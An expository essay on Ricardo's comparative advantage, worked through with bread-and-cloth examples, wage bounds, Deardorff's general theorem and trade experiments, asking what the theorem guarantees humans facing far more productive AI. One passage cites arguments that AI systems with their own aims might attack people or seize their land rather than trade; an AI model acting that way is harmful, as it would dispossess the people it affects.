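# What Comparative Advantage Guarantees When One Party Is Vastly More Productive

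## What Ricardo showed and how the argument is used now

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo gave the best-known demonstration in 1817, with an example about English cloth and Portuguese wine that is still used to introduce students to trade theory. Who should make what depends on what each party gives up when it makes one good instead of another, not on how productive either party is in absolute terms.

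People often go further and argue that the weaker party will be fine because of comparative advantage. The weaker party may be a poor country that opens its ports to a rich one or an unskilled worker in a skilled firm, and lately it has often been humanity, with AI as the stronger one. Whether the conclusion follows depends largely on what "fine" means. It could mean that the weaker party ends up with a little more than it would have had alone, that it can live on what it earns, or even that its stronger neighbour has no reason to take its land. We can start to distinguish these meanings with Ricardo's example.

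### Cloth and wine

The example comes from Ricardo's *On Foreign Trade* (1817), a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Ricardo takes set quantities of cloth and wine, each called a cargo here, and gives the number of men needed to make each in a year.

| | One cargo of cloth | One cargo of wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 men | 120 men |
| Portugal | 90 men | 80 men |

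Portugal, the stronger party here, needs fewer men than England for either cargo. It has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that an hour of Portuguese work yields more cloth or more wine than an hour of English work. The gap is modest, with Portuguese workers about 11% more productive in cloth and 50% in wine.

Suppose the two countries have no dealings with each other, a situation economists call autarky. Each country consumes only what it makes with its own inputs. An input is anything that production uses up or occupies. Ricardo's table counts only labour, but vineyards and looms would also be inputs. Without trade, England needs 120 men to make a cargo of wine for itself, and Portugal needs 90 men to make a cargo of cloth.

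Both countries gain if they swap one cargo for the other. England makes cloth with 100 men and trades it for wine that would have taken 120 of its own men to make. It has the same wine as before and 20 men to spare. Portugal makes wine with 80 men and receives cloth that would have taken 90, so it has 10 men to spare.

Portugal's gain is the puzzling one, because it could make a cargo of cloth with 90 men, while England needs 100. But Portugal trades wine for the cloth, and a cargo of wine takes only 80 men to produce. If 90 men left the looms for the vineyards, they would produce one and one-eighth cargoes of wine, which Portugal could trade one for one for the same amount of English cloth. Ricardo similarly explains that Portugal gets more cloth by growing vines and trading than by moving part of its capital from vines to cloth.

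Portugal is comparing opportunity costs. The opportunity cost of a good is the amount of another good a party must give up to produce one more unit of it. The 120 Englishmen who make a cargo of wine could have made 1.2 cargoes of cloth instead, so that is the opportunity cost of a cargo of wine in England. The 80 Portuguese who make the same amount of wine could have made only about 0.89 of a cargo of cloth, so wine has a lower opportunity cost in Portugal. Taking reciprocals gives the opportunity cost of a cargo of cloth, which is about 0.83 of a cargo of wine in England and 1.125 in Portugal, and is therefore lower in England.

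A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it can produce that good at a lower opportunity cost than the other party. Portugal's comparative advantage is in wine and England's is in cloth, although England is worse than Portugal at making cloth. Because each party's opportunity cost of wine is the reciprocal of its opportunity cost of cloth, neither party can have the lower opportunity cost in both goods. A party that is less productive at everything therefore still has a comparative advantage in something, unless the two parties' opportunity costs are equal.

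Economists call the rate at which the cargoes are exchanged the terms of trade. Ricardo used one cargo of wine for one of cloth, but other rates were possible. Portugal gains as long as a cargo of wine buys more than 0.89 of a cargo of cloth, which is what the same men could have made at home. England gains as long as it gives up less than 1.2 cargoes of cloth for a cargo of wine. Anywhere between those limits, both countries do better than they would without trade, but near 0.89 almost the whole gain goes to England, and near 1.2 almost all of it goes to Portugal.

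Ricardo also pointed out that England trades the produce of 100 men for the produce of 80. A year of an English worker's labor trades for only four-fifths of a year of a Portuguese worker's, yet England still gains.

Historians of economics have revised the usual reading of the four numbers. Most textbooks present them as the labour needed to produce one unit of each good. *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers* reports that Roy Ruffin acknowledged in 2002 that this reading was wrong, and that Ricardo meant the labour needed to produce the whole quantities traded. Piero Sraffa had recognised this in 1930. As Morales Meoqui points out in *Ricardo's comparative advantage vs. "Ricardian" model*, the textbook version adds the assumption that the labour cost of a unit stays the same however much a country makes. The savings of 20 and 10 men don't depend on this assumption,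 because they are simple subtractions. The opportunity costs worked out above and the limits on the terms of trade do depend on it, because they take for granted that 120 men produce exactly 1.2 times as much cloth as 100.

### From two countries to any two producers

The same reasoning can apply to parties other than countries. Ricardo made this point in a footnote about two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes. Ricardo suggests that both men would benefit if the better one made only shoes and the other made only hats.

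Ricardo gives no quantities, but in a month the slower man might make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes, and the faster man 18 hats or 20 pairs of shoes. If the faster man makes 9 fewer hats, he frees half his month and can make 10 more pairs of shoes. The slower man can make up the missing 9 hats by making 9 fewer pairs of shoes. Together they then have as many hats as before and one more pair of shoes, without either working longer, and they share the gain through trade.

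Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, uses an example of two growers to show that a large gap in productivity need not change who should produce what. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows and Adam gives up 4, so Betty should grow the bananas. Then Adam discovers a technique that makes him ten times as productive at both crops. He can now grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, so he has gone from being worse than Betty at both to being much better. But he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas. The same would be true if he became a thousand times as productive at both crops.

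It is the same because Adam improved equally at both crops. Ricardo also considered what would happen if England found a better way of making wine but got no better at making cloth. With his numbers, if England needed about 89 men instead of 120 to make its cargo of wine, the opportunity costs in the two countries would be equal and neither would gain from the swap. (If the number fell a good deal further, Ricardo noted, the countries might trade places, with England making the wine and Portugal the cloth.) Portugal's workers would be as skilled as before, but the country would have lost a profitable trade, and Ricardo concluded that it would produce less cloth and wine together. So even a very large lead does not weaken comparative advantage if it is equal in both goods, but a fairly small, uneven improvement by one party can end the trade.

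### Why the argument has come back

The theorem has historically been used mostly in arguments about tariffs, but AI has brought it back into general debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) cites a March poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Some heads of AI companies encourage this fear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Economists have tended to be more sceptical that AI will cause mass joblessness, and comparative advantage is one reason they give.

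The argument accepts the technologists' premise that AI may become better than people at every task. That would give AI an absolute advantage, which does not determine who does which work. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) compares this to a weaver's workshop, where the master is faster than the apprentice at everything but still leaves him to wind the bobbins, because an hour spent winding is an hour away from the loom. For AI, the scarce resource would be computing power rather than hours. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, is the best-known version of the argument. Smith has since stressed that he called the outcome possible, not certain.

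Hendrickson turns the argument into a rule about costs. Write *w* for a worker's hourly wage and *L* for the amount of some task that the worker completes in an hour; write *c* for the price of a unit of computing power and *A* for the amount of the task that AI completes with it. People keep the task whenever

*w / L < c / A*

A clerk who earns $20 an hour and handles ten forms in that time costs the employer $2 a form, and keeps the work as long as the computing power for one form costs more than $2. Better AI raises *A*, which lowers the right-hand side. But Hendrickson expects demand for computing power to rise and demand for labour to fall, so that wages drop relative to *c* until people are again cheaper for some tasks. He acknowledges that if falling wages keep people in work, wages could in principle fall to subsistence, and he goes on to discuss whether they would.

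Others have objected that the theorem does not justify the comfort people take from it. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) replies to the writer David Oks, who had argued that comparative rather than absolute advantage decides whether AI replaces labour. It argues that a correct statement about production is being used to predict how well most people will live. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes a similar point about an online tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to illustrate the theorem. The tool shows which tasks people should do to maximise joint output, not what they would be paid. Krier had himself acknowledged that the theorem is not enough to ensure that people flourish.

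The theorem is also used in arguments about AI safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that AI systems with aims of their own would then do better by trading with people than by attacking them. In the long run this works only if human labour remains worth buying, and comparative advantage is their main reason for thinking that it could, even once AI is more efficient at everything. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that people are not guaranteed to be in Betty's position, and that it depends on which resource the AI is short of. Eliezer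 Yudkowsky had already objected to similar hopes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), arguing that the theorem does not show that trade is more profitable than taking the other side's land or sunlight.

### What there is to check

Three claims often accompany the theorem. One is that the gains from trade are large. In Ricardo's example they are fairly large. England saves a sixth of the labour it would have needed to make its own wine, and Portugal saves a ninth of the labour it would have needed to make its own cloth. Those fractions depend on his labour figures and on a one-for-one exchange, so they have to be recalculated for a case where one party is a thousand times as productive as the other.

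Another claim is that the weaker party will earn a living wage. Ricardo's table gives the number of Englishmen needed to make the cloth, but not how much food they need. Without that figure, gains from trade don't establish that the workers can live on their wages. Ricardo's own career is a warning against treating the two as the same. Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that workers had nothing to fear from machines, but by 1821 had decided that machinery was often "very injurious" to them.

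The boldest claim is that the stronger party gains more by trading with the weaker party than by using the weaker party's inputs in any other way. In Ricardo's example, Portugal chooses only between buying English cloth and weaving its own. The claim also requires comparing trade with occupying England and using its land for something else, which Ricardo never had to do.

The arithmetic also depends on two assumptions. The first is that each party's inputs are fixed. English land and labour stay in England, and Ricardo thought most English capital would too. Portugal also can't copy its best workers, as the owner of an AI system can copy the system given enough computing power. The second assumption is full employment. England gains from the 20 men it saves by importing wine only if they find something else to make.

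## Write down the theorem with its conditions

In Ricardo's example, Portugal was at most 50% more productive than England. To see what the theorem guarantees when the gap is far wider, consider two parties that can each work 100 hours and want both bread and cloth. In an hour, the weaker party can make 1 loaf or 1 yard of cloth, and the stronger can make 1,000 loaves or 2,000 yards.

### The proof

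The stronger party could bake half a loaf of bread in the 1.8 seconds it takes to weave a yard of cloth. The weaker party gives up a whole loaf to weave a yard. The stronger party therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth and the weaker party has it in bread, and both gain if they trade at any rate between half a loaf and one loaf a yard. At two-thirds of a loaf, for example, the stronger party gets more bread for its yard than it gave up by weaving, and the weaker party hands over less bread than it would have given up to weave the yard itself.

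Suppose each party divides its time equally between the two goods before they trade. Once they trade, the weaker party stops weaving and bakes 100 loaves. It keeps 50, as before, and sells the other 50 for 75 yards. The stronger party can now bake 50 fewer loaves, which frees three minutes of its 100 hours. In that time it weaves 100 extra yards, then hands over 75 and keeps 25.

| | Without trade | With trade |
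|---|---|---|
| Weaker party | 50 loaves, 50 yards | 50 loaves, 75 yards |
| Stronger party | 50,000 loaves, 100,000 yards | 50,000 loaves, 100,025 yards |

Both parties have as much bread as before and 25 more yards of cloth. (The equal split comes from the price chosen here, and another price would have divided the 50 yards differently.)

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Let an hour of the weaker party's work yield *b* loaves or *c* yards, and an hour of the stronger party's work *B* loaves or *C* yards. A yard then costs them *b/c* and *B/C* loaves. If cloth costs the stronger party less, both gain from trading it at any price *p*, in loaves per yard, for which

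*B / C < p < b / c*

On each yard of cloth traded, the stronger party gains *p − B/C* loaves and the weaker party gains *b/c − p*, so both gain when *B/C < p < b/c*. If cloth costs the stronger party more loaves than it costs the weaker party, the stronger party sells bread and buys cloth instead. The theorem also requires each party to want some of what the other sells.

The condition depends only on the ratios *B/C* and *b/c*, so Betty still grew the bananas after Adam became ten times as productive at both crops. If the stronger party became a million times as productive at making both goods, it would still give up half a loaf to make a yard, so the limits on the price would be the same.

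But suppose the stronger party made 1,000 loaves or 1,000 yards of cloth an hour. Each party would then give up one loaf for every yard it made, so no price would benefit both. The weaker party could do no better by trading with its vastly more productive neighbour than by making its own cloth.

A party that is better at everything can still have a reason to trade, though people also make the opposite mistake of assuming it has none. The stronger party here buys bread for the same reason that Portugal bought English cloth. In the 3.6 seconds it needs to bake a loaf, it could weave two yards of cloth, but in the example it can get a loaf for only a yard and a half. The mistake persists. Krugman (1996), in *Ricardo's difficult idea*, took his title from a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about why so many intellectuals remain hostile to evolution by natural selection.

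### The wage rule

By the same reasoning, there is a limit to how far apart the two parties' wages can be. Suppose each party is a country whose employers compete for workers and customers, so that the price of a good equals the wages paid to make it. Let *w* and *W* be the hourly wages in the weaker and stronger countries.

A loaf takes an hour of work in the weaker country and a thousandth of an hour in the stronger one. The weaker country can sell bread only if its loaf is no dearer, so *w* can be at most *W*/1,000. A yard of cloth takes an hour in the weaker country and a two-thousandth of an hour in the stronger one, so the stronger country can sell cloth only if *W*/2,000 is at most *w*. Together these give

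*1,000 ≤ W / w ≤ 2,000*

The stronger country's wage must be between 1,000 and 2,000 times the weaker country's. If it were only 500 times as high, both bread and cloth would be cheaper from the stronger country, and nobody would hire the weaker country's workers until their wage fell enough to make their bread competitive. If it were 3,000 times as high, both goods would be cheaper from the weaker country, and the stronger country's workers would have no customers. Within that range, the ratio depends on the price of cloth relative to bread. In the example, an hour's work earns 2,000 yards of cloth in the stronger country and a loaf, worth a yard and a half, in the weaker one, so the ratio is about 1,333.

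Eaton and Kortum (2012), in *Putting Ricardo to Work*, apply the rule to Ricardo's own figures and find that the English wage must be between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the Portuguese wage. In an example from Ossa's (2025) University of Zurich lecture course, *Ricardian Trade Theory*, one country is three times as productive as another in wine and four times as productive in cheese, so its wage must be three to four times as high. Ossa adds that a company that is worse than its rivals at everything can go out of business, whereas a country's wages fall until it can sell something.

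If the stronger party's productivity rises equally in both goods, its wage rises relative to the weaker party's, but the limits on the price stay the same. If the stronger party became a million times as productive, the price of cloth would still have to be between half a loaf and one loaf, but the stronger party's wage would have to be between a billion and two billion times the weaker party's. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ricardian Trade Model* (2016) makes the general point that relative productivity determines who makes what, while absolute productivity determines how well off the countries are compared with each other. The wage rule gives only the ratio of the two wages, so it doesn't show whether the lower one is enough to live on.

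### What the proof takes for granted

The bread-and-cloth proof relies on several conditions that the example didn't state. Some are usually listed. The open textbook chapter *The Ricardian Theory of Comparative Advantage* assumes, among other things, that goods move between countries at no cost, that workers can change industries but not countries, and that everyone always has a job. Trade economists tend to leave other conditions unstated.

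Each party has 100 hours before and after trade, and neither can take over the other's hours. An hour the stronger party spends baking is therefore an hour it can't spend weaving, so it gives up two yards of cloth for each loaf. If it could easily get more hours, by copying its workers or taking over the weaker party's inputs, it would give up only what it needed to get the extra hours for each loaf.

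Opportunity costs also depend on full employment. The stronger party gains by buying 50 loaves because it uses the three minutes it saves to weave. The weaker party has to move 50 hours from the loom to the oven. If its weavers stood idle instead, it would lose 50 yards of cloth and have no extra bread to sell. Ossa rules this out by assuming that wages adjust until everyone has work.

Exchange also has to be voluntary. If each party can turn down an offer and live from its own work, neither will accept a trade that leaves it worse off than in autarky, which is the only alternative to trade in the theorem. A weaker party that expects to be punished for refusing might agree to terms that leave it worse off than if the two had never met.

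A related condition is that property is secure. The weaker party can fall back on its own bread and cloth only if nobody takes these goods or the land and tools it needs to make them. In *Trade in the Shadow of Power*, Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011) observe that trade theory has assumed at least since Ricardo that property rights are perfectly defined and cost nothing to enforce. They call this assumption untenable between countries, because there is no authority above states to define or enforce such rights.

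Trading costs must be smaller than the difference in opportunity costs, which in the example is half a loaf a yard. If transporting a yard of cloth and the bread traded for it uses up more than half a loaf, no price leaves both parties better off. Time spent on the deal counts too. The stronger party bakes half a loaf in 1.8 seconds, so even at the best possible price it loses from the trade if it spends longer than that on selling each yard.

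The proof also assumes that each party is one person who works, eats the bread and wears the cloth. That person is better off with more cloth and no less bread. But when the party is a country, the bakers may get the extra cloth while the weavers lose their customers.

Two other assumptions on the MIT OpenCourseWare list are needed only for narrower results. One is constant returns to scale, which textbooks added to Ricardo's example and which means that each unit takes the same amount of labour however many are made. Without it, the parties could still gain from a small trade if their opportunity costs differed at their starting point, but the limits on the price would shift as they traded more. The other is competition, which the wage rule needs, though two people can make a mutually beneficial trade without it.

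### Possible trades and actual ones

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a mutually beneficial trade exists. The parties may not find it, may not trust each other, or may fail to agree on a price because each prefers a different one. Governments can also forbid trade. Ossa uses the example of Japan, whose rulers banned nearly all contact with outsiders in 1639. The country stayed almost closed until American military pressure opened it in the late 1850s, which was hardly the voluntary exchange the theorem describes. By 1873 Japan was importing three times as much per head as China, which suggests that the ban had kept its people from many trades they would have wanted to make.

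A party can gain from trade without everyone in it gaining. Suppose the weaker party is a country of 100 people who each work an hour, 50 as bakers and 50 as weavers. Before trade, a yard of cloth buys a loaf of bread. Afterwards it buys only two-thirds of a loaf. A weaver who learns to bake gains, because a loaf now buys a yard and a half. A weaver who can't learn gets a third less bread for each yard, while the bakers get 50% more cloth for each loaf.

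The standard Ricardian model rules this out by assuming that all workers in a country are identical and can change industries at no cost. *The Ricardian Theory of Comparative Advantage* therefore concludes that everybody gains. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a model with only one kind of labour can't address how trade affects the distribution of income.

Economists who want a more general model often treat the whole country as one consumer with a single set of preferences. Deardorff (2005), in *Jagdish Bhagwati’s Contributions to the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, says that the assumptions needed to justify this are "far too stringent to be believed". People who earn their incomes in different ways may want different things, and trade changes their incomes as well as the prices they pay. He credits Bhagwati with showing in 1967 that even the usual prediction about which goods a country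 exports depends on an unstated assumption of this kind.

Even without assuming a single consumer, a country's gain can still mean that the winners could compensate the losers and remain better off, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

### More than two goods

With two goods, it is enough to compare one pair of opportunity costs. With thousands, the rule that a country exports whatever it makes relatively cheaply can fail for particular goods. *Weak Links in the Chain of Comparative Advantage* (Deardorff, 1979) shows that countries' exports follow a ranking of goods by comparative advantage even when trade faces tariffs or transport costs, and also when some goods are ingredients of others, but may not when both are true.

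A year later he found a version that holds much more widely. The theorem in Deardorff (1980), in *The General Validity of the Law of Comparative Advantage*, concerns all of a country's trade taken together. List the country's net exports of every good, counting imports as negative, and multiply each by the price that the good had in that country under autarky. The total is zero or less:

*p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + … + pₙTₙ ≤ 0*

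Here *p₁* is the autarky price of the first good, *T₁* is the country's net exports of it, and *n* is the number of goods. At autarky prices, the country's exports are therefore worth no more than its imports. In the bread-and-cloth example, a yard was worth one loaf to the weaker party before trade. It exports 50 loaves and imports 75 yards, so its total is 50 − 75, or −25 loaves. A yard was worth half a loaf to the stronger party, which exports 75 yards and imports 50 loaves. Its total is 37.5 − 50, or −12.5 loaves.

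Leaving aside transport costs, the proof compares the value of three bundles of goods at autarky prices: what the country consumed before trade, what it consumes with trade, and what it produces with trade. A country open to trade can still make and consume what it did before, so in competitive markets it ends up with a bundle it likes at least as much. That bundle can't have been cheaper than the old one at autarky prices, or people would have bought it, or something even better, before trade. The goods the country now produces can't be worth more than the old bundle at those prices, because competitive producers were already making the most valuable output they could. So, at autarky prices, the country's consumption with trade is worth at least as much as its production. Consumption minus production equals imports minus exports, which gives the theorem.

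The proof allows for any number of goods and countries, several kinds of input, tariffs and transport costs. It requires competitive markets, and Deardorff rules out export subsidies and increasing returns to scale, in which doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. He starts with the single national consumer, which he calls a "fiction", but shows that the proof works without it if a suitable redistribution of income leaves every individual better off.

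The gains from trade still hold in the general version, since the first step of the proof is that the country likes its new bundle at least as much as its old one. The prediction about exports holds only on average: the country tends to export goods that were relatively cheap under autarky and import those that were relatively expensive, but this doesn't determine whether it exports or imports any one good. Similarly, in work on Ricardian trade in which countries also import ingredients, Deardorff found that small trade costs can change which goods a country exports, but that the gains from trade are unambiguous.

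The theorem is stated as "zero or less" because one of the parties may gain nothing. Deardorff could have ruled this out with an extra assumption, but that would have excluded Ricardo's own model when the countries differ in size. A large country may keep making both goods after it opens to trade. Prices then stay at that country's autarky level, and it consumes what it did before. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this is most likely when one country is far larger or more productive than the other, as in the bread-and-cloth example. The weaker party can supply at most 100 loaves and the stronger party wants about 50,000, so the stronger party has to keep baking. If its bakers and weavers compete, a yard of cloth sells for half a loaf, and the whole gain goes to the weaker party. Ossa therefore writes that countries as a whole "usually gain and never lose".

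### Evidence from Japan and the laboratory

The theorem is hard to test because it relates a country's trade to the prices it would have without trade, and almost every country trades. Japan's opening to trade provided a rare exception. Harrigan (2001), in *Specialization and the Volume of Trade*, reports that the economists Bernhofen and Brown compared Japan's prices before it opened with the goods it traded by the late 1860s and found that Deardorff's inequality held. Prices might have changed over those years for reasons unrelated to trade, but Harrigan found the historical argument against this plausible and considered the result real evidence for the theory. That evidence concerns which goods Japan traded. The version of the study he reviewed did not measure how much the country gained, and the inequality can't show how any gain was shared among its people.

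Another way to avoid the problem is to build a small economy whose autarky prices the experimenters know. Noussair, Plott and Riezman (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Patterns of International Trade*, did this in ten experiments with groups of 8 or 16 students, who earned real money. In the Ricardian version, they divided the participants' roles between two countries and gave each country a supply of an input that could not leave it. A unit of the input made 3 units of good Y or 1 of good Z in the first country, and 1 of Y or 2 of Z in the second. Consumers sold the input to producers in their own country, and producers could sell what they made in either country. The markets ran for nine to eleven periods of about ten minutes each, and nobody told the students what their country should specialise in.

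Under perfect competition, the first country should have exported 18 units of Y per period and the second 16 units of Z. The researchers estimated that exports were settling at 14.4 and 16.1 units, neither significantly different from the prediction. The countries also came close to complete specialisation, after starting well short of it.

Prices fitted the competitive model less well. Both goods sold for more than it predicted, and the researchers rejected it as an exact description. Producers also paid less for the input than the value of its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit. In the first country, a unit of the input made 3 units of Y but earned its owner the price of only about 2.2. In the second, it made 2 units of Z and earned the price of about 1.4. Noussair and colleagues suggest that producers wanted compensation for risk, because they had to buy the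 input before they knew whether their goods would sell. The shortfall matters for the wage rule, which assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add. It shrank over time, but in these markets the pattern of trade was close to the theory well before wages were.

In some sessions, the experimenters put a tariff on Z and kept the revenue, so the tariff worked like a transport cost. Exports of Z then settled at about 1.4 units per period, although the competitive model predicted 6. Trading costs thus reduced trade by more than the model predicted.

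Harrigan doubts that such an experiment can show whether comparative advantage matters in the real world, since the researchers built its conditions into the economy. He sees it as a test of whether markets find gains known to exist. On that narrower question, Noussair, Plott and Riezman later reported in *Production, Trade, Prices, Exchange Rates and Equilibration in Large Experimental Economies* (2007) that the competitive model was also good at predicting which way prices and quantities would move in larger economies.

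Nowbutsing (2006), in *Fragility of Comparative Advantage in Higher Dimensions*, got a less encouraging result with three countries and three goods, where the efficient arrangement is harder to find. There are six ways to give each country a different good, and the efficient one is the one whose three labour requirements multiply to the smallest number. In five experiments with 12 students each, the predicted pattern of trade appeared in only one of the three countries. The students did not fully realise the gains available in the other two.

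Neither Nowbutsing's experiments nor the 1995 Ricardian experiments included a country that was worse at everything. Each country was the most productive at making the good it was supposed to export, so a student who looked only for the most productive maker of each good would have reached the same pattern of trade.

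## Work out how large the gains are and who receives them

In the bread-and-cloth example, both parties gain at any price between half a loaf and one loaf per yard of cloth, but near either end of that range almost all the gain goes to one of them. Ricardo didn't ask where in such a range the price would settle, but the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill did in his essay *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* (1844).

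### Mill's correction

Mill thought Ricardo had carelessly written as if each country gained the whole difference between the two countries' costs, when they have to share it. Mill supposes that 10 yards of cloth take as much labour as 15 yards of linen in England and as much as 20 yards in Germany. If 10 yards of cloth trade for 20 of linen, England gets 5 more yards of linen than it could have made with the same labour, and Germany gains nothing. If they trade for 15, Germany gets the whole gain. If they trade for 18, England gains 3 yards of linen on every 15 it could have made itself, and Germany gives up 2 fewer yards of linen than the 20 it would have forgone to make the cloth.

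Demand determines which of these prices the countries settle on, and the country keener to buy gets the worse terms. Suppose they start at 17 yards of linen for 10 of cloth, and at that price the Germans want 1,000 lots of 10 yards of cloth but the English want only 800 lots of 17 yards of linen. The Germans can't pay for all the cloth they want, so they offer 18 yards of linen. Linen is now cheaper for the English, who take 900 lots of 18 yards, and cloth is more expensive for the Germans, who cut back to 900 lots. Each country's exports now pay for its imports, so the price stays at 18.

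In Mill's extreme case, one country gets all the gains from trade. The Germans want a fixed amount of cloth and wouldn't take more at any price, while the English want more linen than that much cloth will buy. English sellers keep lowering their price, but the Germans buy no more cloth. The price can fall to 15 yards of linen, at which point England could just as well make its own. Mill adds that Germany would do well to keep the price just above 15, so that English linen makers stay out of the market, and this would leave England a small gain. He expected such cases to be unusual. He thought an equal split was more likely than any other single ratio, but that most splits would be unequal.

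Mill returned to the subject in *The Principles of Political Economy* and accepted a friend's criticism that demand alone might not settle the price, because trade could balance at several prices. He added a second influence, the amount each country can make for export once it stops making what it imports. That amount depends on the size of each economy, which matters a great deal in the bread-and-cloth example.

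### A small seller and a huge buyer

Suppose both parties always spend half their income on bread and half on cloth. The weaker party can supply only a tiny share of the bread the stronger one wants, so the price of cloth stays at half a loaf a yard as long as the stronger party's bakers and weavers compete with one another.

The weaker party then bakes 100 loaves, keeps 50 and sells 50 for 100 yards. It goes from 50 loaves and 50 yards to 50 loaves and 100 yards. The stronger party gives up 100 yards for 50 loaves. It could have baked those loaves itself by weaving 100 fewer yards, so it gains nothing.

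If the weaker party gets twice as much cloth and the same amount of bread, its real income rises but does not double. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Paul Samuelson (2004) measures real income for people who split their spending equally between bread and cloth by multiplying the two quantities and taking the square root. By that measure, the weaker party's income rises 41%, from 50 to about 71.

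The weaker party can't do better than that as long as the stronger party's opportunity costs stay the same, however productive the stronger party becomes. A more uneven lead would help it far more. If the stronger party could weave 100,000 yards an hour but still baked only 1,000 loaves, a yard would cost a hundredth of a loaf, and the weaker party could have 50 loaves and 5,000 yards. Its real income would be ten times as high as in autarky. This is the strongest argument for expecting large gains from a vastly more productive partner. But all of the increase is in cloth, and as long as the weaker party trades bread for cloth, it can't have more than the 100 loaves it bakes.

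The smaller party benefits from its size because it sells too little bread to push down the price. Mill concluded that, other things equal, the richest countries gain the least from a given amount of trade, because their larger demand for foreign goods worsens their terms of trade. In Samuelson's model of trade between China and the United States, a smaller Chinese population would raise income per person in China and reduce the American gain. He says non-economists tend to guess the opposite.

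The advantage of being small disappears when there are many weaker parties. Suppose identical weaker parties compete to sell bread to one stronger party. Up to 1,000 of them can each sell 50 loaves at the best price, because the stronger party wants 50,000 loaves at that price. With more than 1,000 sellers, the stronger party stops baking altogether, and the sellers bid against each other for its cloth. With 1,500, a yard trades for three-quarters of a loaf, and each seller has about 67 yards instead of 100. With 2,000, a yard trades for a whole loaf, and each seller is back to 50 loaves and 50 yards. The stronger party now has 100,000 loaves instead of 50,000 and as much cloth as before, so it receives the entire 41% gain. Who gains from trade between a few very productive traders and billions of less productive ones therefore depends on their total output as well as their output per hour.

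The weaker party's gain also depends on competition among the stronger party's sellers. If one owner controlled all the stronger party's cloth, it could charge just under a loaf a yard and leave the weaker party barely better off than without trade. A government can do something similar by taxing exports. Mill showed that such a tax can sometimes give the exporting country more of the gain, and that if foreigners go on buying almost as much as before, the country can even collect more from them than the tax itself. He thought the result too uncertain to be worth trying, because foreign buyers might turn to other suppliers or make the goods themselves. The weaker party can also weave its own cloth, but that only stops the price from rising above one loaf a yard.

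### The cost of making a deal

Suppose the stronger party takes the whole gain by charging one loaf a yard. It trades 50 yards for 50 of the weaker party's loaves. To weave the 50 yards, it bakes 25 fewer loaves, so it ends up 25 loaves ahead. Its 100 hours of work are worth 100,000 loaves, so the gain is 0.025% of its income. It could bake those 25 loaves in a minute and a half.

The stronger party is better off not trading if finding the weaker party, agreeing on terms and collecting the bread take more than a minute and a half of its 100 hours. (It could get about 29 loaves instead of 25 by offering one all-or-nothing bargain, which would raise the limit to about a minute and three-quarters.) The limit shrinks as productivity grows. A party that could make a million loaves or two million yards an hour would still gain only 25 loaves, which it could bake in less than a tenth of a second.

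If the weaker party arranges the trade instead, at half a loaf a yard it could spend up to 29 of its 100 hours doing so before it would be better off without trade. Trade between very unequal parties is therefore much more likely to survive if the weaker one can do this work, for example by delivering the bread and accepting standard terms. Having many weaker parties also helps. If 1,000 of them sell through one market, the stronger party can gain up to 25,000 loaves, which is worth 25 hours of its time, easily enough to run the market.

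Mill treated the cost of carriage as a deduction from the gains of trade. The country that pays the carrier doesn't necessarily bear the cost, since the price may shift in its favour. He also noticed that countries make many coarse, bulky goods for themselves because carriage would cost more than trade would save. *The Empirics of General Equilibrium Trade Theory* (Bernhofen, 2010) describes a 1977 model that formalises this by ranking all goods by how much better one country is than the other at making them. When transport is costly, each country exports the goods at its own end of the ranking, and both make the goods in the middle for themselves. As transport gets more expensive, the middle grows and only goods near the ends of the ranking are still worth trading.

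### When the stronger party improves

The theorem compares trade with no trade at all, so it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will do as well from trade next year as it did this year.

Suppose the weaker party has been buying cloth at half a loaf a yard, and the stronger party then doubles the bread it can bake in an hour to 2,000 loaves, while it can still weave 2,000 yards. The stronger party now gives up one loaf for each yard it weaves, as the weaker party does, so neither can gain from trade. The weaker party goes back to weaving its own cloth and has 50 loaves and 50 yards. It has lost half its cloth, although it is as productive as before and nobody has cheated it or imposed a tariff. The stronger party has twice as much bread as before.

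Other improvements would have had different effects. In each case below, the stronger party is still so large that the price equals that party's own cost.

| Stronger party's output in an hour | Its cost of a yard | What the weaker party has |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 loaves or 2,000 yards (the original case) | half a loaf | 50 loaves, 100 yards |
| 2,000 loaves or 4,000 yards | half a loaf | 50 loaves, 100 yards |
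| 1,000 loaves or 4,000 yards | a quarter of a loaf | 50 loaves, 200 yards |
| 2,000 loaves or 2,000 yards | one loaf | 50 loaves, 50 yards |
| 4,000 loaves or 2,000 yards | two loaves | 100 loaves, 50 yards |

The weaker party gains when its partner gets better at making what it buys, and loses when its partner gets better at making what it sells. In the last row, the stronger party has improved so much at baking that the weaker party switches to selling cloth and buying bread. The theorem guarantees only that the weaker party never ends up with less than 50 loaves and 50 yards.

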